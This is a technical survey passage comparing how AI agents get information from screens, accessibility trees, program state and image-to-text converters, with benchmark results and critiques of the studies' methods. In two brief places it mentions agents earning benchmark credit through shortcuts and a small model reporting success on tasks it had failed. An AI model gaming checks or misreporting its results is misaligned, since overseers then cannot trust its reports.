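The separate inputs nearly eliminated the drop under four of the changes, but partly because of how the team set up the test. A planner turned every rewording into the same command before it reached the model, so rewording could not affect the model. The object locations came from the simulator because the system's own locator failed on objects that don't resemble their names, such as a "cream cheese" that is a plain blue box. The simulator's locations stay correct in bad light or noise, when a real locator would make mistakes.

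Even perfect locations did not help when the camera moved, because the model had learned which movement goes with each place in the image, and those pairings no longer hold from a new viewpoint. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using three-dimensional positions instead, which would require depth measurements and a calibrated camera. π0.5, which has no separate perception module, was more robust overall, probably in part because it is larger (3.3 billion parameters against 56 million) and was trained on large amounts of robot data.

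The separate inputs helped more clearly on a real robot arm, where the system used its own locator. The robot learned one skill on each of two objects and then had to apply each skill to the other object, for example rotating a banana when it had only practised rotating a carrot. The system earned 91.7 percent of the available points and π0.5 earned 38.2 percent, although each combination had only six trials. π0.5 usually chose the right object but performed the skill it had practised on that object.

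Separating language from vision can also make a model less sensitive to wording. Yin and Zhang found that in VLA-Adapter, a reworded instruction still carried the right meaning, but processing it together with the changing camera image altered the vectors enough to disrupt the part that chooses movements. Replacing the camera image with a fixed one in the branch that processes the instruction raised success on reworded tasks from 46.8 to 61.6 percent. Using a separate text encoder for the instruction and retraining the part that chooses movements raised it to 70.9 percent.

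They then built ParaVLA, which encodes text and images separately and combines them only when choosing movements. It scored 92 percent with the original instructions and 91 percent with reworded ones, but that test appears to have used only one rewording per task. On the full set of 4,092 reworded episodes, it scored only 72.5 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for π0.5, which has more than ten times as many parameters. However, switching to a larger image encoder did not bring the gains that models processing images and text together usually get from scale, so ParaVLA's advantage may not last as models grow.

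## Choosing between screenshots, interface structure and program state

An agent can get much of the information it needs without using images. Different parts of most tasks also suit different channels, so a developer can choose a channel for each part instead of one for the whole agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a month of receipts in a spreadsheet, enter the total on an expenses website, and check that the chart in a report doesn't cover any text. The agent can use code to read and write exact values in the spreadsheet file. It can't reach the website's database, which is on someone else's server, but it can find the right field in the accessibility tree if the page labels its fields properly. It needs a screenshot to check the chart, because whether the chart covers text depends on how the program draws the page.

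In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give their agents a written guide that sorts work by where the data is located. The table summarizes the guide.

| What the agent has to change | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A file that no running application has open | Code | Values are exact, and the agent can read the file back |
| A document open in an application | The application, through the accessibility tree or, failing that, the screen | The application saves its own copy over the file |
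| Application or system settings | The settings window, through the accessibility tree | A running application may write its old settings back |
| A page on a signed-in website | The browser that is already open | Only that browser has the login |
| An image, drawing or layout | The accessibility tree for menus, the screen for everything else | Shapes on a canvas have no names |

Even with exact access to a file's data, an agent can lose its edits if the file is open in an application. If the agent edits a spreadsheet on disk while LibreOffice has it open, LibreOffice keeps showing the old version, and saving from LibreOffice then overwrites the agent's edit.

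Code access can also let an agent skip steps that the program normally runs. An agent could set `email_receipts` to `true` directly in the online shop's database, but this would bypass whatever else the shop does when a customer presses Save, such as sending a confirmation.

### A formula and a typed number

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for program state with a spreadsheet example. Suppose cells B2 to B6 contain 310, 200, 180, 250 and 300, and B7 displays 1,240. B7 may contain the formula `=SUM(B2:B6)` or a typed 1240, and the two look identical on screen. If the agent corrects B3 to 250 at the user's request, the formula changes the total to 1,290, but the typed number stays at 1,240 and is now wrong.

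A spreadsheet with the formula `=SUM(B2:B6)` in cell B7 can produce exactly the same screenshot as one with the number `1240` typed there. No method that uses only that screenshot can tell the two files apart, even with a perfect vision encoder. A few lines of Python that open the file and print the value of B7 can, because they return either `=SUM(B2:B6)` or `1240`.

This applies to a single screenshot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can click on B7 to read the formula in the bar above the sheet, but it must first identify a possible problem, and the click adds a step.

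Reading program state through code can also miss information. Yang and colleagues argue that it recovers the part of the state that a task touches, but a query returns only the requested values. Printing cell B7 doesn't reveal that row 4 is hidden, or that column B is so narrow that the user sees only "####". The Python library in their example also writes formulas without calculating them, so a new total isn't computed until a spreadsheet program opens the file.

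Yang and colleagues expect program state to help whenever code can reach the target, even if one step of the task is visual. They expect no advantage when the outcome is how something looks, as in photo editing or page layout.

### StateAct on long tasks

Yang and colleagues tested this idea on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Tasks in its predecessor, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, take about two minutes. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and reacting to a new email that arrives partway through. Each task has about 27 checks on the final state. An agent achieves full success only if it passes every check, but it earns a partial score for the ones it does pass.

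StateAct is an agent harness whose main agent works through a shell, Python and a file editor, and can't control the mouse or keyboard. The main agent looks for where an application stores its data, such as a calendar's database, and reads or edits the data there. It hands websites to a second agent that works from the DOM, and steps that code can't perform to a third agent that uses screenshots and clicks. The harness also keeps a written plan, summarises old parts of the conversation, and runs a separate check before the agent may finish.

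The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8, in percent.

| Configuration | Full success | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot baseline | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 |
| StateAct without the final check | 23.1 | 57.5 |
| StateAct without the plan and summaries | 21.3 | 58.7 |
| StateAct with the main agent operating the screen itself | 18.5 | 51.3 |
| Shell only | 15.7 | 45.9 |

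StateAct completed about seven more tasks than the screenshot baseline and cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. The effect of reading program state is hard to isolate because the harness differs from the baseline in many other ways. Removing the final check eliminates 3.8 of the 6.3 points gained in full success, and removing the plan and summaries eliminates 5.6.

Yang and colleagues attribute the largest share of the gain to acting on program state, because the partial score fell by 10.3 points when the main agent operated the screen itself. But the main agent apparently kept its code tools in that test, so the drop may instead show the value of delegating screen work. A cleaner test would keep the plan, summaries and final check, and remove only the code.

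The shell-only agent scored below the screenshot baseline, so code alone was not enough. It scored 15.7 points below StateAct, but it also lacked the other agents and the final check, so the lack of screen access explains only part of that gap.

Another experiment changed only the model that operates the screen. In the normal configuration, the main agent used this model in 28 of the 108 tasks and in 1.1 percent of its steps. Replacing it with a weaker 31-billion-parameter model lowered the partial score from 61.6 to 43.2 percent. If the whole loss had come from those 28 tasks, each would have lost 71 points on average, so the main agent probably delegated differently with the weaker model, or chance differences between runs contributed. Even so, screen control can matter a great deal on long tasks when the agent seldom uses it. On four benchmarks with shorter tasks, the same replacement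 changed the score by at most 2.2 points.

The efficiency comparison has a similar weakness. StateAct needed more model responses per task than the baseline (155 against 103) but produced less than half the output text. Some of that reduction may come from shorter reasoning, because the baseline ran with maximum thinking while StateAct let the model adjust its amount of thinking.

Yang and colleagues conclude that using program state moves the main bottleneck from perception to reasoning. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete, they attribute 38 to reasoning errors, such as misreading the instructions. But reasoning may already have been the main bottleneck for agents that use screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* found that these agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user, but seldom failed at basic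 control of the interface.

The advantage was also small on easier tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original benchmark, StateAct completed 78.4 percent of tasks and the screenshot baseline 77.3 percent. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that small misreadings accumulate over hundreds of steps, though the plan and summaries may also help more on long tasks.

An agent with code access has more ways to satisfy a benchmark's checks without doing the work as a user would. OSWorld 2.0 audited its tasks for credit earned through files, programming interfaces or browser storage, which reduces the risk of such shortcuts but can't rule them out.

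### Letting the model choose the channel

StateAct builds the preference for code into the harness, while the system in *Hybrid Computer Use* lets the model choose. It takes an ordinary coding agent with its own shell and adds two tools, one for the accessibility tree and one for screenshots and clicks. The accessibility tool can perform several actions in one call, wait for a result and return what changed. On the settings page, a single call could tick "Email me receipts", wait until the tree shows the box as checked, and press Save.

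Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld. For comparison, they tested CUA Driver, an open-source interface with the same three channels.

| Configuration | Score (%) | Model responses per task | Input tokens per task (millions) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.6 | 28.6 | 0.94 | 351 |
| No visual tool | 66.1 | 32.2 | 0.91 | 352 |
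| No accessibility tool | 62.8 | 33.3 | 1.05 | 402 |
| No written guide | 64.0 | 33.5 | 0.96 | 386 |
| CUA Driver | 62.3 | 40.7 | 2.18 | 501 |

Removing the accessibility tool lowered the score by 2.79 points, or about ten tasks. The drop is small but consistent, since the worst run of the full system (64.95 percent) beat the best run without the tool (63.53 percent). Removing the visual tool changed the score by no more than it varies between runs, but the agent needed 12 percent more responses.

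Screenshots may still be necessary. The accessibility tool can itself return a screenshot, so the agent may still have seen the screen without the visual tool. About a third of the tasks use LibreOffice's spreadsheet, slide and document programs, which rely heavily on menus and dialogs. Every configuration also kept the shell, so the experiment can't show how much program state contributed.

CUA Driver offers the same channels as the full system but scored 3.3 points lower, so the way an interface presents a channel can matter as much as whether the channel is there. The written guide also made a difference. The accessibility and visual tools rejected 17.4 percent of the model's calls as malformed without the guide and 1.4 percent with it.

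#### Different models, different channels

The best mix of channels also depends on the model. All four models in the study scored higher with Hybrid Computer Use than with CUA Driver, but they used it very differently. GPT-5.4 made 80 percent of its desktop calls through the accessibility tool, and removing the visual tool barely affected its score. Claude Opus 5.5 made 94 percent of its desktop calls through the visual tool, so the same change would remove its main tool.

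Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most, 12.9 points, mainly on tasks where it had reached the 100-step limit with CUA Driver. More efficient tools let it finish within the limit, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that it understood the screen better.

Several models combined the channels within one task. In about 30 percent of the tasks where GPT-5.4, Gemini or Grok 4.7 used the visual tool, they used it only to view the screen and did all clicking and typing through the accessibility tool.

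#### Results on OSWorld 2.0

Newer models have raised scores on the long tasks more than new interfaces have. The table combines results from *Hybrid Computer Use* and from Yang and colleagues. The standard loop relies mainly on screenshots and on mouse and keyboard actions.

| Interface | Model | Partial score (%) | Full success (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | about $72 |
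| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.6 | 26.9 | about $7.80 |
| Standard loop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 | 27.3 | $13.94 |
| Standard loop | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | $28.43 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | Claude Opus 5 | 72.1 | 35.2 | $22.67 |
| CUA Driver | GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 31.5 | $10.05 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | GPT-6 Astra | 72.4 | 32.4 | $10.03 |

Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in the standard loop raised the partial score by 13.5 points. Giving Opus 5 the hybrid interface added another 3.8 points. The 13.5-point figure is approximate because StateAct and its baseline used the June release of the benchmark, while the Opus 5 results come from the August release.

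Steel's *osworld 2* leaderboard lists a higher result for Claude Fable 5.1, with a partial score of 77.9 percent and full success on 41.7 percent of tasks. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

### When only the running application has the information

Source code doesn't contain everything a user of the program can see. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 105 software-repair tasks under two conditions. Code-only agents could read and edit the source and run builds, tests and their own scripts. Hybrid agents could also view screenshots of the running application and operate it with mouse and keyboard. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed.

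| Kind of software | Tasks | Code only | Code and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 36 | 27.8 | 66.7 |
| Games | 29 | 17.2 | 37.9 |
| Server operations | 20 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Mobile apps | 20 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Average of the four | – | 11.3 | 59.9 |

The average gain of 48.6 points is far larger than any effect in StateAct or Hybrid Computer Use, and most of it comes from access to information. In one mobile task, the agent has to animate a set of gears to move as an assembly drawing specifies. The drawing exists only inside the running app, and the rules barred code-only agents from reaching it through a web server, a network request or browser automation. Code-only agents therefore had to guess how the gears connect, while GPT-6 Astra with screen access worked out all 23 connections.

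Wang and colleagues labelled 63 of the tasks, including all the server and mobile ones, as depending on material of this kind. Screen access raised success on these tasks by an average of 24 to 48 points, depending on the kind of software. On the other 42 tasks, where the instructions and source code specify everything, the average difference was 0.0 points for websites and −0.6 for games.

CUA-SWE therefore doesn't show that pixels are better than structured data. A third group of agents, allowed to query the running application through the DOM or the network, would help to compare them. These agents could probably have read some of the server responses, though they would still have needed vision to interpret a drawing. An agent builder should check that code can reach the information a task depends on before removing the agent's access to the screen.

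The near-zero averages may also understate the value of viewing screenshots. On website tasks, a hybrid agent's correct repair counted as a failure if the agent had never viewed one. Individual cases also show a benefit. In a drawing program, GPT-6 Astra repaired a resizing fault, then tested the program by dragging the object out of its frame. The object became deselected, which revealed a second fault, and the model repaired that too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 repaired only the first fault.

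### Tools that a model doesn't use

A hybrid agent benefits from an extra channel only if the model uses it well. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Screenshots or Tools?* with two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it acts. Both versions could use screenshots and clicks, as well as text tools that operate applications directly, drawn from a library of 120. For example, one tool call can turn a heading red, which would otherwise take four clicks.

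On 309 tasks, the tools raised the success rate from 30.5 to 34.5 percent for the version with reasoning but lowered it from 25.4 to 19.5 percent for the version without. The version without reasoning didn't use the spreadsheet tools, sometimes used tool names that didn't exist, and more often reported success on tasks it had failed. The two versions differ in other ways too, so Fan and colleagues don't claim that the lack of written reasoning caused this.

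Even the reasoning version called a tool in only 55 of the 230 tasks for which a suitable one existed. Tools could help with 16 of the 17 tasks for the media player VLC, but neither version called one.

Fan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a small bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the model used a tool rose from 3 to 33 percent, but success on tasks outside the training set didn't improve. Many of the calls ran but had no useful effect. These included all 23 attempts at find-and-replace with a search pattern, where the tool could return a success message even when the pattern had matched nothing.

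A developer who rewards or demands tool use may therefore get more tool calls without better results. Fan and colleagues suggest training on verified examples of tool use from stronger models, but they have not yet tested this. Their results come from a small model, whereas the larger models in Hybrid Computer Use benefited from their extra tools.

### What agents can do with screenshots alone

The main argument for screenshots is that they are available for any application a person can see, even if its developer supplied no accessibility data or programming interface. Agents that rely on screenshots have also improved greatly since XLANG Lab introduced OSWorld, when the best model completed 12.24 percent of its tasks and people completed 72.36 percent.

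By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0 percent of OSWorld-Verified without an accessibility tree or code actions, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark's official results. The best entry on the full leaderboard, which also admits systems with extra channels, completed 90.2 percent. Fable 5's result shows that an agent can exceed the human baseline on short desktop tasks without structured data, although the comparison is approximate because the score comes from one run and the baseline comes from the original version of the tasks.

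The results vary much more across operating systems. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 longer tasks, giving them only screenshots. These are the success rates, in percent, of people and the three best models.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
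| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |

Each platform has 48 tasks, so each task counts for about two percentage points. The drop from Linux to iOS is far too large to be chance. Screenshots work the same way on every platform, so a lack of coverage can't be the cause. The models may have had less practice with Apple's systems, and phones use controls such as picker wheels that need different movements. OSWorld runs on Linux, so a high score there is weak evidence of how the same agent would perform on an iPhone.

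Shen and colleagues list misread screens and clicks on controls next to the intended one among the most common failures. They also found cases in which the screen looked right but the application had not saved the result. Better perception would not fix these cases, because the screenshot already showed what the agent expected.

### Gaps in accessibility data

Accessibility data would be the obvious addition on platforms where screenshot agents do badly, but in desktop applications this data has gaps like those Vardanyan found on web pages. According to *Hybrid Computer Use*, custom-drawn controls may be missing from the accessibility tree, and a long list may contain only the rows on screen. On Linux, the harness may first have to switch on the accessibility service.

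The tree can also omit a change that the agent has just made. In the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility tool, but the updated tree didn't include the new value. The model took a screenshot, saw the word in the field, and then pressed OK through the accessibility tool.

Shen and colleagues used screenshots in all their main tests, partly because accessibility data can be incomplete or unavailable. Their software supports accessibility trees, but they did not report results with them, so it is unknown whether structured data would close the gap on iOS and macOS.

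*Hybrid Computer Use* provides a little evidence for macOS. GPT-5.4 completed 25 of 28 tasks and made half its tool calls through the accessibility channel. All the tasks used Apple's own applications, such as Safari and Contacts. Applications from smaller developers may have worse accessibility data.

Before relying on the tree, a developer can measure its coverage by listing the visible controls by hand on the screens the agent will use, then counting how many appear in the tree with the right role, name and state. Repeating the count after a few actions would catch values that fail to update. It helps to count missing and mislabelled controls separately because they lead to different errors. If the Save button is missing, the agent may take a screenshot and look for it, but it has no reason to do so when a Delete button is labelled "Save". If it takes a screenshot anyway, it has to decide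 which source to believe.

### Tokens, money and time

Screenshots add many input tokens because the harness resends recent ones at every step. In Fan and colleagues' tests, each screenshot took about 2,000 tokens and the model received the last four. Keeping only the last two cut the input from 337,000 to 226,000 tokens per task, but the success rate fell from 34.5 to 30.6 percent.

Training can remove that loss. Fan and colleagues trained the model with two screenshots in its history and without the screenshot that normally follows a successful tool call. The trained model completed 37.8 percent of tasks, compared with 33.0 percent for the untrained model with the longer history, and its input cost was 53 percent as high. Most of the gain came from tasks in the training set. The two models performed about equally on the other 235 tasks, so the main practical benefit is the lower cost. However,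 dropping the screenshot is risky because it may be the only sign of failure when a tool reports success but has changed nothing.

Structured text can take more tokens than an image. *Hybrid Computer Use* reports that OSWorld 2.0's standard accessibility output takes 30,526 tokens for one window of the note-taking application Obsidian. That is more than six times the limit for one image on current Claude models. The same window takes 1,237 tokens in Hybrid Computer Use's own compact format, which leaves out empty containers and repeated labels. CUA Driver returns both a tree of interface elements and a screenshot by default, which probably helps explain why it used more than twice as many input tokens as Hybrid Computer Use.

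Cost and speed don't always improve together. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 long tasks that mix code and screen work, Hybrid Computer Use with GPT-5.4 cost $1.89 per task, compared with $3.67 for the benchmark's official agent. But it took 33 minutes instead of 21. With GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, Hybrid Computer Use cost the same as CUA Driver and took 38 minutes instead of 48.

Wang and colleagues list the cost of what appear to be the same GPT-5.4 runs as $2.52 per task in one table and $0.504 in another. The saving over CUA Driver is 55 percent by the first figures and 49 percent by the second, so the relative saving is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

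For someone paying for finished work, a more useful figure is the cost per task divided by the rate of full success. On OSWorld 2.0, a fully completed task costs about $350 with Claude Opus 4.8 in the standard loop, $90 with Opus 5 in the same loop, and $64 with Opus 5 and the hybrid interface. It costs about $29 with StateAct and $31 with GPT-6 Astra and the hybrid interface. These amounts include the model's failed attempts, but not the time a person spends identifying them.

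## Converting images to text with a separate model

Sometimes the harness has only an image. A remote desktop sends pixels without an accessibility tree, a scanned invoice has no DOM, and a drawing program paints its own controls. In these cases, a developer can have a separate model convert the image to text for the language model. The language model depends on that text, so any mistake in it carries through to every later step.

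The table compares four kinds of converter, using the ticked "Email me receipts" box as the example.

| Converter | Possible text | Usually kept | Usually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | "A settings page with several options enabled" | The general scene and main objects | Small details, exact values |
| Text extraction | `Email me receipts` | Exact wording, often with positions | Ticks, icons, greyed-out controls |
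| Screen parser | `14: "Email me receipts", box (404, 622, 420, 638)` | Names and positions of controls | Controls it misses, and often their state |
| Detector with serializer | `checkbox, ticked, x=412, y=630` | Type, position and confidence for known categories | Everything outside those categories |

A person can read the output of all four, which isn't possible with visual tokens. Misread words are easy to spot by comparing the text with the screenshot, but missing controls are harder to notice because nothing in the text marks the gap. If the output includes positions, a developer can draw them as boxes on the screenshot and look for controls without one, but captions don't allow this check.

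### Captions

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information captions lose. Models described 657 images, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answered about 50 multiple-choice questions per image using only the descriptions. The table shows how many points lower its scores were than those of the describing model answering from the image itself.

| Describing model | Photographs | Documents | Product pages | Robot and first-person scenes |
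|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

The better models lost least on the documents and product pages, which are screenshots and so are closest to an agent's work. These models are now at least a year old. The losses also include the text-only model's own mistakes. GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, which probably raised its score on the images.

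Lengthening captions from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points on average, but going to 471 words added less than half a point. Giving the captioner a checklist of things to cover made the captions worse. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0 to 72.4 percent, because it tended to fill in the list like a form instead of describing the page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 2 points on documents, so a developer who wants to use a checklist should test it with their own captioner.

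An agent may also have to caption a screenshot before it knows which details it will need, for example when it stores earlier steps as text. Kim, Min and Jung (2026) tested this in *Read Before You Use* by having Qwen3-VL-4B answer questions about an agent's past experiences from several versions of the same memory.

| Memory contains | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 53.9 |
| Reference captions from the dataset | 75.6 |
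| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.6 |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 46.9 |
| Original images and Qwen3-VL-4B's captions | 52.1 |

The model scored far higher with reference captions than with images, but this comparison favors text because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that those captions could answer. Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B contained enough information to answer 67.3 percent of the questions, and those by GPT-4o-mini 60.8 percent. If the model had answered these questions as accurately as it did with reference captions, and failed all the others, it would have scored 50.9 and 46.0 percent. Its actual scores were close to these, so most of the gap between them and its score with reference captions probably comes from what the captioners left out or got wrong.

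Telling the captioner the question doesn't necessarily help. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) found that ordinary captions worked better than question-specific ones when a text-only model did the reasoning. A captioner that misjudges which details matter may leave out the ones the reasoner needs.

### Text extraction and screen parsers

Text extraction is the safest of these methods when the answer is a string, and it accounts for the good two-pass results on rendered text reported earlier. A developer can also ask the model to mark uncertainty in its output, as Sun and colleagues did by telling their models to write "[illegible]" wherever a word was unclear.

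Combining a vision model with text extraction software can introduce new errors. *Coati* (2026), a phone agent, uses text extraction to repair a vision model's description of the screen. An early version replaced the vision model's text with the extracted text, which turned "1.3M subscribers" into "3M sul" and "Background" into "F Backgr". The current version never overwrites the vision model's text. Accuracy also depended on the extraction software. On 96 test phrases, one program matched 77 percent and another matched all of them, while the vision model matched 91 percent.

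Training on the relevant kind of screen can reduce errors. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) trained a model to write out screenshots as lists of elements, which lowered its error rate from 25.62 to 1.56 percent of elements. On a stricter set, whose text matched no training example, the error rate was 2.92 percent. Even at 1.56 percent, more than half of screens with 50 elements would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

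Screen parsers add the positions and names of controls. OmniParser, a widely used parser, uses one network to find controls and another to describe icons. The descriptions matter because similar icons can have different functions. *CUA-Suite* (2026) gives the example of an icon that means "play" in a music player and "run" in a programming tool. According to *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), OmniParser can also limit its list of elements to the 50 most relevant, which saves tokens but could remove the control the agent needs.

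Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, found that OmniParser V2 located 48.3 percent of the target controls in desktop screenshots and 48.9 percent in phone screenshots. They counted a control as found only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the boxes' combined area, so some of the misses were probably loose boxes. Their own parser, ScreenVLM, found only 6.6 percent of phone targets by this measure, although its boxes covered 84.7 percent of the targets' pixels. An agent might still click the right place with such boxes, but it couldn't rely on them to separate neighbouring buttons.

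Further training on web pages raised OmniParser's results to 53.6 percent on desktops and 55.2 percent on phones. Identifying controls was much harder than locating them. On web pages, ScreenVLM's overlap score was 0.606 out of 1 when only position counted and 0.197 when the element type also had to be right.

Results were similar for office software. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well parsers could list every usable control in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Both versions of OmniParser had an F1 score just above 0.40. F1 combines the share of listed controls that are real with the share of real controls that the parser lists, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5 and three older OpenAI models scored between 0.019 and 0.128. Excel was particularly difficult, with an average of about 410 elements per test screenshot, compared with 79 in Word.

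Mu and colleagues used accessibility data as the answer key, so gaps in that data could also have affected the scores. They judged names by similarity of meaning, which is too lenient for an agent that must tell "Undo" from "Redo". A developer can get more useful figures by repeating the human check in *MobileDreamer* (2026), where three people compared extracted elements with 300 screenshots and counted misread, invented and missing elements separately.

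### Letting a text-only model ask for another look

In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *Be My Eyes* (2025), a small vision-language model describes an image and a larger text-only model asks it follow-up questions, for up to five turns. The table gives accuracy in percent on four tests of college-level knowledge and mathematics.

| System | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
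| GPT-4o with its own vision | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o without vision, questioning Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, questioning Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without any image information | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same reasoning model. GPT-4o did worse on three of the four tests when it relied on the smaller model's descriptions. DeepSeek-R1's higher scores come partly from stronger reasoning, since it beat GPT-4o on MathVision without any information about the images.

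The follow-up questions added only 0.6 to 1.8 points over a single exchange. The system also doesn't test text alone, because the model that sees the image gives the final answer. Huang and colleagues trained that model on conversations that led to correct answers, so the training data left out many images that were hard to describe.

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the describing model tools for cropping and text extraction. This model fills in a record with a description and a confidence level of low, mid or high, and the text-only model can return the record with a request for more detail. In one example, the first description mentioned a church but not the animal on a poster outside. The describing model then examined the poster and reported a dove.

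With a 3-billion-parameter describing model and an 8-billion-parameter reasoner, SeeingEye scored 60.8 percent on MMMU, against 51.6 percent for a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model. The larger model's best result in three tries was 60.7 percent, at about the same cost. The value of repeated requests is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that going from one round to three raised accuracy on the image-only version of MMMU Pro from 34.2 to 44.6 percent, but their main results list the complete system at 33.3 percent on that test.

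*Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) objects that such a model still reasons only about what its tools return. Further queries about the image help if they target the right details, but if the first description omits a warning, there is little to prompt the model to query for it.

### Detectors and a serializer on a campus robot

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, compared a text route, which used detectors and a serializer, with a vision-language model on the same scenes. They used recordings from a robot on a university campus and asked questions such as which object is nearest, how far away the nearest bench is, and how many bikes are visible. The questions covered only objects within 40 metres and in the camera's field of view, so the text route could not score higher by using information about things outside the picture.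 Each question had three possible answers.

In the text route, two detectors look for objects. The system accepts an object if either detector is at least 50 percent confident or both are at least 35 percent confident. A third, general-purpose detector can add objects of a kind that neither of the others found, but the system always marks these as uncertain. When the team let this detector add objects freely in early tests, it reported up to 86 benches in an image that had none.

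The system then estimates each object's distance in four ways, including from its height in the image and from the two front cameras, and takes the median. It calculates direction as θ = arctan((c − u) ÷ f), where u is the object's horizontal position, c is the center of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The serializer converts distance to "under 5 meters", "5 to 15 meters" or "over 15 meters", and direction to left, center or right, with the boundaries at 15 degrees. A standard Qwen2.5 text model then answers from the resulting text. The competing approach gives the image to Qwen2.5-VL.

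Xu and Sankar fixed their test for success before running the final 1,328 questions. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Size of text model | Text route | Text route with perfect detections | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 78.92 | 96.99 | 74.62 |
| 3 billion | 76.73 | 92.47 | 69.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 73.57 | 86.60 | 61.14 (moondream, 1.4 billion) |
| 0.5 billion | 51.43 | 61.52 | 61.14 (moondream, 1.4 billion) |

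The text route scored 4.3 points higher at 7 billion parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.9, and 7.6 points higher at 3 billion. It scored lower at 0.5 billion, but that comparison is uneven because moondream is almost three times as large as the text model and belongs to a different family. Still, the smallest text model got only 61.5 percent right even with perfect detections, so it clearly had trouble using the text.

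With a newer generation of models, the text route scored 6.0 points higher at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it scored 2.3 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

#### Where the advantage came from

The comparison used an untuned vision-language model, but the text route's detectors had trained on recordings from the same campus. Xu and Sankar never tested a detector on a recording it had trained on, so it could not rely on memorised scenes from that recording. Unlike the vision-language model, though, the detectors had still been trained on images from the robot's cameras and surroundings. The text route also used two cameras to judge distance, while the vision-language model received one image.

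The text was also fitted to the expected questions. The serializer's distance phrases had the same boundaries as the answer options, so the text model often only had to find the right phrase. When the serializer wrote distances in metres instead, the text route lost 71 percent of its lead at 3 billion parameters and 83 percent at 7 billion. The text route still led by 4.1 and 7.4 points when the team reworded every question and answer, so its advantage did not depend on matching the exact words. Its gains came from distance and counting questions, and at 7 billion parameters it did 6.2 points worse at naming the nearest kind of object.

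The two routes performed about equally well after equal task training. When trained on the same 16,000 examples, the 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and text model scored 84.41 percent and 83.96 percent respectively, a difference well within what chance could produce.

#### The cost of new questions

Xu and Sankar also wrote 3,974 questions that the serializer had not been designed for. Some used boundaries of 7 and 22 metres, and others compared distances between kinds of objects or counted objects within a radius. At 7 billion parameters, the text route scored 58.60 percent and the vision-language model 54.48 percent. Both scored about 20 points lower than on the earlier questions, and the text route kept its small lead.

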